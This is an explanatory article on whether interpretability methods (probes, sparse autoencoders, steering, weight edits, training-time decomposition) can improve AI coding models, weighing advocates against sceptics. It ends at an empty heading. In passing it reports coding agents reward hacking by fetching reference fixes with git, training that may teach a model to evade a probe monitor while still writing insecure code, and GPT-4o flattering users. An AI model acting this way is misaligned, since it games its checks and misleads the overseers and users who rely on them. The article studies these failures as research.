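# Using interpretability findings to improve AI coding systems, and whether understanding internals yields better models

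## How coding models work and what it means to look inside them

Interpretability is the study of which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and what each of them does. A coding model is a large language model used to write, complete and repair programs. Building one requires very little interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only have to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Whether understanding those mechanisms could make coding models better is an open question. To follow the evidence, a reader needs to know how these models produce code, how people judge its quality, and what researchers can read or change inside a network.

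### Writing a program token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or, in code, runs of spaces. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary as the next token. A sampling rule picks one, the surrounding software appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that adds one to each element of a list, and the text so far ends in `return [i +`. A good model gives most of the probability to `1`. Generation also needs a stopping rule. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They stopped generation at strings such as the start of a new function or class, because Codex would otherwise keep producing functions beyond the one requested.

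Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt leads to one fixed program. Sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, gives more varied programs. Neither method runs the code. A coding agent can run it, because it is a model that is allowed to issue commands, edit files and run tests. The output of those commands becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its next token.

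### Three stages of training

Training sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an openly released coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 80 billion weights and uses about 3 billion at a time. The team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives a fairly full account of how such a model is made.

The first stage of training teaches the model to predict existing text and code by adjusting its weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The Qwen team took a general model that had already been through this stage and trained it the same way on trillions more tokens. These included source code in 370 programming languages and about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories, which show how files depend on one another. This training favours likely code even when it is wrong, and public repositories contain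 many common mistakes.

Developers next fine-tune the model on requests paired with good responses, or on recorded sessions in which an agent completed a task. The Qwen team filtered these examples by having another agent try the proposed code and commands, then removing responses that did not work.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, software runs the attempt against tests, and training makes the choices that led to a pass more likely. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, says that reinforcement learning optimises correctness directly, while fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a dataset. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example solutions, but it does need many problems with tests. The Qwen team made roughly 800,000 such problems by adding bugs to working repositories, keeping a bug only if the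 existing tests failed with it and passed once it was removed.

The same approach works at small scale. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) describes fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on GLM-4.7-Flash, using compiler errors and failing tests as practice material. The best configuration solved 45.2% of 26 C++ tasks in the first round and 61.5% after a second round with test feedback. Those figures come from selected trials, and six of the tasks also appeared in training, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works.

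A test result gives a coding model little information to learn from. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on training coding agents without running tests, points out that tests cannot rank two attempts that both pass or both fail. A failed test also doesn't show which of several hundred tokens was the mistake.

### Scoring code by running it

The usual measure of a coding model is pass@1, the share of problems that its first attempt solves, where "solves" means that the program passes every test. Chen and colleagues estimated it from many attempts per problem, as a case of the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If n attempts at a problem include c that pass, then

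pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so 50 passes in 200 attempts give 0.25. Chen and colleagues print three sample problems on which a single Codex attempt passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005; a benchmark made of just those three would have a pass@1 of about 36%. Their actual benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each.

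Many researchers now run one greedy attempt per problem and count each problem as solved or unsolved, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). On a set of 164 problems, each additional success raises the score by 0.6 of a percentage point, so a two-point gain from an intervention means about three more problems solved.

Unlike most other kinds of writing, code can be checked by running it. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, gave similar ranges of scores to correct and incorrect programs. Running the code avoids this problem, and programmers judge each other's work in much the same way.

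The result is only as good as the tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% when researchers added 80 times as many, because some programs that had counted as correct failed on inputs the original tests didn't cover. Models can write tests too, but *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that these are often unreliable. The Qwen team kept the candidate tests on which independently generated solutions most agreed. This helps against stray errors, but presumably much less when all the solutions share the same misreading of the problem.

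Ordinary tests don't measure other qualities of code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists vulnerability to attack, maintainability and readability among them. A function that pastes user input into a database query will return the right rows in every routine test, but it will also let an attacker read the whole table. Security needs its own checks, and the Qwen team added tasks that require writing secure code or repairing a vulnerability. Whether a program does what the user intended is even harder to test, because each test is based on one person's reading of the request, and a program can pass it without doing what the user wanted.

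A claim that a method makes a coding model "better" can mean different things. The model may solve more problems, which pass@1 measures. It may produce fewer faults of a particular kind, such as insecure queries or malformed commands, and these can disappear without changing pass@1 if no test checks for them. Or it may do less reward hacking, which is earning the training reward without doing the task. For example, agents in the Qwen team's training learned to fetch the reference fix with git commands. Reward hacking raises the measured score, so a method that stops it can make the model look worse on the measure people usually quote.

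### Layers, heads, neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current coding models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. While a model processes a text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. These differ for every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

The most studied activations belong to the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. It starts out as a representation of the token itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods aimed at improving models, write the effect of one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

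new x = x + A(x) + F(x + A(x)).

Here A is the output of the attention block, which consists of several attention heads. Each head moves information between positions. Some of its weights determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and others determine what it copies from them. A head might, for instance, copy a parameter's name from a function's first line to where the body uses it. F is the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each of its units, called neurons, responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own vector in proportion to the strength of that response. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

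Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can break a prediction down into contributions from individual heads and neurons. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the entire prompt. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded activations at this last token before the answer begins and labelled each recording by whether the resulting program passed its tests.

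### A direction in two dimensions

Single neurons are mostly a poor guide to properties such as "this code is wrong", because they respond to several unrelated things. One published example reacted to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a vector in activation space that they take to stand for a property. The simplest way to find one is to average the model's activations on examples with the property and subtract the average on examples without it.

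Imagine a model whose activations have two entries in place of thousands. Before programs that turn out correct they average (2, 1), and before programs that turn out wrong they average (1, 3). The direction from wrong to correct is

(2, 1) − (1, 3) = (1, −2).

The midpoint between the averages is (1.5, 2). A new activation's score comes from subtracting the midpoint, multiplying the result entry by entry with the direction, and adding the products. For (1.5, 1.5), the difference from the midpoint is (0, −0.5), and the score is 0 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 1. A positive score falls on the "correct" side. The two averages score 2.5 and −2.5, so this activation leans towards "correct" but isn't typical of it.

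That scoring rule is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Researchers usually fit the direction and the threshold to labelled data, then test the probe on examples that weren't used to fit it.

Steering adds a multiple of the same direction to the activation while the model generates code. Adding half the direction to (1.5, 1.5) gives (2, 0.5) and raises the score from 1 to 3.5, which is above the average for correct programs. Adding the whole direction to the wrong average, (1, 3), gives the correct average, (2, 1). But adding four times the direction to (1.5, 1.5) would give (5.5, −6.5), which is so far from both averages that later layers may turn it into nonsense. Even an activation typical of correct programs does not guarantee that the model will write a correct one.

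### Finding and changing what matters

A probe needs a property that someone has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of searching without one. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … ,

where each f is a feature (a direction), each a is its strength on the current text, nearly all the strengths are zero, and b is a constant. Training penalises two things, the error in rebuilding x and the use of many features at once. Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 times the width of the activation as the usual size for the dictionary; Tahimic and Cheng worked with one 8 times as wide, on Google's small Gemma-2 model. Ideally each feature matches one concept a person can name. The names are people's guesses, however, and the rebuilt activation never quite equals the original.

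Neither tool shows what a component causes, so researchers change the model's internals and observe the effect. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting a head's output to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a different run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying an activation from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two countries. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Repeating such tests across a network is one way to do localisation, which means finding the layers, heads or neurons responsible for a behaviour. This is slow because each test requires a new run of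 the model, so researchers often shortlist candidates with approximations that need less computation.

Steering stops when the researcher stops adding the vector. A weight edit changes chosen weights directly, without an ordinary training run, and its effect lasts. Tahimic and Cheng used one to stop a model from writing a direction d, scaled to length one, into the residual stream, by replacing every matrix W that writes to the stream with W − W dᵀd. In the two-dimensional example, the same subtraction turns the vector (1.5, 1.5) into (1.8, 0.9). If it were applied to every activation, the probe would give them all the same score and could no longer tell any two programs apart. A gentler alternative is to train the model as usual but update only the weights that localisation has picked out.

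### Using a signal and understanding a mechanism

Suppose the second number in the example simply rises with the length of the problem statement, and the model tends to fail on long problems. The probe would then separate correct from wrong programs fairly well without measuring anything about the code. A developer could still use it to decide which programs a human should review, but steering along the direction would be unlikely to fix a bug.

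Zhang and colleagues warn that "Decodability is not causality". Sharkey and colleagues go further, arguing that probes should only suggest hypotheses when used on their own, because they can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. The blog Astral Codex Ten says that a linear probe teaches very little about how a model works. Probes can still be useful without explaining the mechanism behind a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow, correlational descriptions could help to flag worrying behaviour.

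A successful intervention is stronger evidence, particularly when an equally large push along an unrelated feature has less effect. Tahimic and Cheng used such a push as their control. But an intervention still leaves most of the computation unexplained, because it can show that a direction influences whether code works without showing how the model gets from the problem statement to an algorithm.

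Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. Under this definition, a successful use of activations counts as understanding only if it relies on knowledge of those mechanisms. This requirement is easy to overlook because usefulness is also part of the definition. Someone who understood a coding fault in this sense could name the components that produce it, predict which new prompts will trigger it, and change those components with the expected result.

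## The case that understanding leads to better models

A developer who understood a coding fault that well would not have to retrain the model without knowing whether it would help. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published by the American start-up Goodfire in February 2026, gives the fullest argument that interpretability can make this possible. It criticises current development as "an expensive process of guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward in a way they hope will help, and train again. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training, to forecast general performance, but not to predict whether a particular batch of examples will also teach a coding model to hide error messages.

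Control engineers would call ordinary training an open loop, like a heater that runs on a timer whatever the temperature of the room. Goodfire proposes to close the loop, as a thermostat does, by using interpretability to observe what a model learns from each example and correct it during training. It calls this intentional design. The contrast is a little overdrawn, since developers already test models partway through training and can change course. But those tests measure a model's behaviour rather than its internals, and they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

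Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The company announced a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation shortly before its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, and chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gave the interview in Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

### Taking an update apart

Training lowers a model's error by gradient descent. For each example, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers and computes how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and training moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. One example can therefore change many things about the model at once. Goodfire gives the example of a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better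 at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

To see both effects in a single update, Goodfire used the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature j it computed

score of j = average over tokens t of aⱼₜ (fⱼ · gₜ),

where aⱼₜ is the feature's strength at token t, fⱼ is its direction, gₜ is the gradient at that point in the residual stream, and the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add that gives a probe's score. Suppose the text has one token and the dictionary has two features: arithmetic, with direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and pirate speech, with direction (0, 1) and strength 3. If the update would push the activation by (0.2, 0.4), arithmetic scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and pirate speech scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. (A positive score here means that training would strengthen the feature.) By this measure the text teaches three times as much pirate speech as arithmetic.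 Goodfire's real decomposition also turned up features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with mathematics.

Once the parts of an update are labeled, a developer could in principle keep what it teaches about arithmetic without the pirate dialect. The instruction could come from a person who writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", or from a second language model that checks each update against written principles. For code, Goodfire mentions compiler errors and stack traces, which list the function calls active when a program crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces this text to a pass or a fail, while Goodfire hopes to use the text itself to decide which parts of the network should change. This is still a proposal, and the company's first practical result concerns hallucinations (false statements that a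 model presents as fact), not code.

### Not fighting backpropagation

According to Goodfire, a model eventually learns the dialect even if developers subtract the pirate direction from every gradient, which in the small example would leave (0.2, 0). As long as the training texts contain pirate speech, any change that makes pirate speech more probable will lower the error. A real activation has thousands of entries, so gradient descent reaches the same behaviour through other, unblocked directions.

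A naive use of probes has the same problem. Suppose a probe detects insecure code, and a developer adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the probe fires. Backpropagating through the probe computes how to change the activations to lower the penalty, and the easiest change may be one that stops the probe from recognising insecure code while the code remains just as insecure. Goodfire concedes that simple versions of the idea fail in this way.

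Goodfire's rule is "not to fight against gradient descent". In the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, McGrath recommends shaping the loss landscape, meaning the way the training error rises and falls as the weights change, so that the wanted behaviour is also the easiest to learn. Preventative steering, which Goodfire lists among its inspirations, shows how that might work. Researchers add the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training. If the training examples contain pirate speech, for instance, the model already produces it, so the examples put less pressure on the weights to change. When the researchers stop adding the direction, the habit should largely disappear. Goodfire also applies the rule in its experiments with a probe as a source of reward, where it runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. As evidence that such methods hold up, the company reports that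 training has not bypassed them "in our experiments so far".

Goodfire argues that gradient descent would still do all the learning, and that interpretability would only use extra computation to choose what the model learns. This is its answer to readers who will suspect a return to building human ideas into AI systems by hand. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that such efforts have tended to lose to general methods that use more computation.

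### What has to be true

Interpretability findings can improve coding models only if those models contain structure that corresponds to something developers care about. Some evidence that models have such structure comes from outside coding. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic researchers watched their model Claude complete a rhyming couplet. Features for candidate rhymes were active before the line began, although the researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. A coding model might similarly hold information about a program before writing it. Tahimic and Cheng tested this by looking for signs of failure in a model's activations just before the answer begins.

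Researchers must also be able to find all of the structure. McGrath gives the example of the days of the week, which lie roughly on a circle in the model, although a sparse autoencoder may give each day a separate feature. A developer who wants to change how the model handles weekdays gains little from adjusting one day at a time as each appears in the training data. In code, the equivalent would be a correction that fixes an off-by-one error in `for` loops but leaves it in `while` loops. Attempts to trace particular coding faults to heads, neurons or features show how close current tools come to finding the whole structure.

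The intervention also has to take less work than adding data, or generalise better. Goodfire admits that a developer could remove the pirate dialect without looking inside the model, by generating mathematics solutions in plain English or by training on pairs of answers with and without the dialect. It claims that selecting which parts of an update to keep needs no extra data and works on every example, including those whose side effects nobody predicted. Balsam and McGrath can also cite work in which Goodfire researchers distinguished the weights a model used for memorised facts from those it used for general reasoning. Removing the memorisation weights improved performance on some reasoning tasks. That result again comes from outside coding. In coding, adding data is an unusually strong alternative because software can create and check new problems automatically. The relevant experiments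 are those that train only the weights identified by localisation, let one model edit another's weights, or use a probe as a reward, provided that they include ordinary training as a baseline.

Goodfire acknowledges that its techniques so far shape relatively simple behaviours, and that a feature's meaning can drift during training, which would make its label outdated. It also acknowledges that long sessions, which coding agents learn from, produce far more activations than anyone can yet interpret. The podcast's host says in his introduction to the interview that Balsam and McGrath acknowledge that the methods are immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

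### Support from outside Goodfire

The best-known advocate outside the company is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. velocityeleven, in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, quotes his remark that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He compared AI progress to a bus that its passengers can't slow down but can try to steer. Amodei has a stake in the matter, since Anthropic does a good deal of interpretability research. His reasons also concern safety more than writing better programs.

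Amodei's proposal to use interpretability as a test set, an independent check on a finished model, can conflict with intentional design. If developers have already used the same tools to train the model, a clean result may only mean that the model has learned to pass the tools' checks. Goodfire calls this "a real tension" and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. It is not yet known whether two techniques that read the same activations would be independent enough.

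Dean Ball connects interpretability to performance more directly. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he describes the field's aim as steering a network's workings "toward more performant, reliable, and aligned AI", and he imagines developers switching off the parts of a model responsible for cheating. They could do this if someone solved interpretability, which he says the field is very far from doing. In 2024 he wrote that neural networks might never be perfectly explainable. An essay by a researcher at Goodfire prompted him to return to the subject.

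### Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata disputes the field's reason for giving up on studying single neurons. The usual explanation for a neuron that responds to unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each one. It can do this because concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts with something like a sparse autoencoder before they can study the network. But according to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model this way reported different results.

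Cammarata helped propose superposition and now thinks it was mostly a mistake. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. When he looked at the images again, he saw that they share a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. (*New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, says he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.) When he retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

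In language models, he attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and develops related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Qwen team. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is presumably either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output, since neurons in such a model can produce both. The Hindustan Times reports a second estimate, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Sampling error is about four percentage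 points either way, so it is not the main worry. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, by what he calls its most generous measure.

If he is right, developers could skip the sparse autoencoder and study the model's own neurons, which also have the advantage of having their own weights to edit. He expects the work to get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. Finally, he suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels that idea "highly speculative".

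The blog thezvi calls the essay a solid contribution but objects that the figures of 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. The 90% is for a different and much newer model. The GPT-2 XL sample removes that difference, but the criterion also changed. In 2023 one language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, another tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score depended on how well the predictions matched. The newer criterion, having one main meaning, is easier to meet because a neuron can still have offshoots that a short explanation would miss. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations he counts and on what he accepts as one thing. Counting only strong activations, in small samples, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an older paper,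 reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in a standard language model.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and he still sees several of Cammarata's examples as mixtures. Other researchers count meanings differently. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents an automated method that splits a neuron's activity into clusters of meaning. Its example neuron has one cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Cammarata might well count that as one job with an offshoot. Cammarata thinks the exact count matters little and that the important question is why two things share a neuron. But the count matters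 to developers, because editing the neuron to change one use will probably disturb the other.

Nanda also doubts that a correct label for every neuron would explain the network. A neuron for pointed objects might have one effect alone and a different one when it fires with a neuron for socks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in the same summary, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since Hilton's concerns how a whole network computes its answers and Cammarata's concerns what single neurons respond to. Neuron labels could therefore fail to explain a fault such as an insecure database query. A model may have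 one clearly labelled neuron for SQL and another for user input, and still write the unsafe query because of how later layers combine the two.

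## The case for doubt, and the demand that internals beat simpler methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticize mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay on the commentary site AI Frontiers. The field tries to reverse-engineer a network from its neurons and its circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out some task. Hendrycks and Hiscott rest much of their case on the possibility that a combination of many neurons across many layers has no short description. They want the field to get fewer resources, and they advise planners to assume that it will fail.

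Other researchers share much of this disappointment but would still use a model's internals wherever doing so beats a simpler method, whether or not anyone understands the whole network. The two positions rely on some of the same experiments, so they are easy to confuse.

### Whether a short explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott first point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The weights are about a billion times larger. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably make the model far smaller. They quote a similar argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved the problem ages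 ago.

A summary could still capture the main patterns, but it would lose the edge cases, which Hendrycks and Hiscott consider essential to both performance and safety. Software has many edge cases. For example, a function may work on every list except an empty one, and a description of how a model usually writes loops wouldn't help anyone find that bug.

The argument is strongest against a complete explanation of a model. A developer who wants a model to stop writing insecure database queries only needs to understand the components that cause that fault. Describing them might take a few lines or involve most of the network, and the length can't be judged from the size of the weights file.

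In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) takes up this objection and several others. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. He wrote it for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, so his first readers were already sympathetic. Being able to read every number in a network makes experiments easier, but it doesn't make the explanation any shorter. Potts accepts that current approaches may fail, and takes that as a reason to look for better ones.

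Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, looked convincing until a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months in 2023 finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Critics chose these examples, but in each, an explanation looked right until somebody tested it under different conditions.

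The two instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop it, and the essay credits it with making models more honest and harder to attack. The directions that researchers use for probes and steering are patterns of this kind. So although the essay is perhaps the best-known attack on the field, the two accept working with activations and object to starting from the smallest parts.

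### Whether analysis has driven progress

Another reason for doubt is that better data, larger models and more training explain much of the recent progress, while interpretability seems to have played little part. The Qwen team's recipe for its coding model is consistent with this. If Sutton's bitter lesson also applies here, any gains from interpretability won't last.

Potts replies by listing contributions from analysis. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method of attributing a classifier's decisions. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts also credits analysis for how current models track word order. Early transformers marked each token with its absolute position. Researchers who studied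 the resulting representations found schemes that scale better, which helped make very long inputs possible. Coding agents benefit from this whenever they read many files at once. Potts argues that more computation alone wouldn't have fixed the old scheme, and that the new ones didn't require building human knowledge into the model.

But he defines interpretability very broadly, to include any extensive study of how networks learn and behave, even informal analysis guided by intuition. A sceptic could accept every example on his list and still doubt that tracing circuits will improve a coding model. Most of the examples also concern architecture design, whereas Goodfire promises control over what a particular model learns.

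Potts concedes more to the sceptics on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree, people noticed this from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

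### Sparse autoencoders against a plain probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. This is some of the most damaging evidence, and it comes from researchers who had hoped for the opposite result. They also said their team would give SAE research a lower priority. The task doesn't involve code, but it directly tests whether SAE features are useful to someone who already knows what to look for.

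The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe uses every entry of the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features should use only the concepts that matter. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's refusals, that weren't in the training set. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion weights.

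The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with 5 to 20 features fitted it well but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

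Part of the cause was that the SAE had lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. The team also considered the possibility that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. "Insecure code" could easily be the same kind of category.

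SAEs did help prepare the experiment. Only the harmless group of prompts contained questions, and one of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks. The team removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also uncover such flaws in a dataset. Across a wide range of classification tasks, SAEs sometimes beat ordinary methods on an individual dataset, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, the researchers say that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them and disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. There are a few exceptions, such as an Anthropic study,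 mentioned by Smith and colleagues, in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting requests related to biological misuse.

No one has a list of the true features in a real language model, so an SAE trained on one can't be checked against them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. According to the conference version, three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but the result shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. Goodfire's method of splitting up a training update depends on having the right ones.

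Activations can still be a useful source of information despite these results, since the linear probe that beat the SAEs reads them too. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probe worked, and they think such probes could already monitor advanced models with little compute.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Changing a model's behaviour is harder than detecting a property, and the simpler alternatives to interpretability are stronger. A developer who wants safer database queries can ask for them in the prompt. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares such simple methods with steering. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that AxBench found prompting and fine-tuning often outperform interpretability methods. The AxBench paper's subtitle is blunter: "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse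 Autoencoders".

AxBench uses a language model as a judge. It gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well the response expresses the intended concept, how well it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

where C, I and F are the marks for concept, instruction and fluency. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a steering vector that forces the word "cake" into every sentence earns nothing if the text stops making sense.

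Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this score in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* to test an assumption behind much SAE research, that features people can understand are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three open models with roughly 2, 3 and 9 billion weights, varying the SAE design and the number of features active at once. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they took 100 features from each SAE and tried six strengths on ten instructions, using five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five for the final test.

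More interpretable SAEs tended to steer better, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's tau of 0.298). Across all pairs of SAEs, ignoring ties, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and disappeared at 500 or more.

Average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. A response with no zero marks scores at least 1, so if the researchers computed the score response by response, at least four in five responses must have scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. Wang and colleagues then ranked features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens. Steering with the best groups raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report a 52.52% improvement over the best earlier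 way of choosing features, but the average scores in their table imply only about 30%.

They also claim that interpretability stops mattering among the features that steer well, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The correlation they give (−0.069, indistinguishable from zero) is between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from better feature selection. An SAE that steered well from the start has less to gain, so we can't tell from this correlation whether the more interpretable SAEs still steered better in the end. The main result still shows that a readable label is only weak evidence that a feature will be useful for steering.

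### Using internals wherever they win

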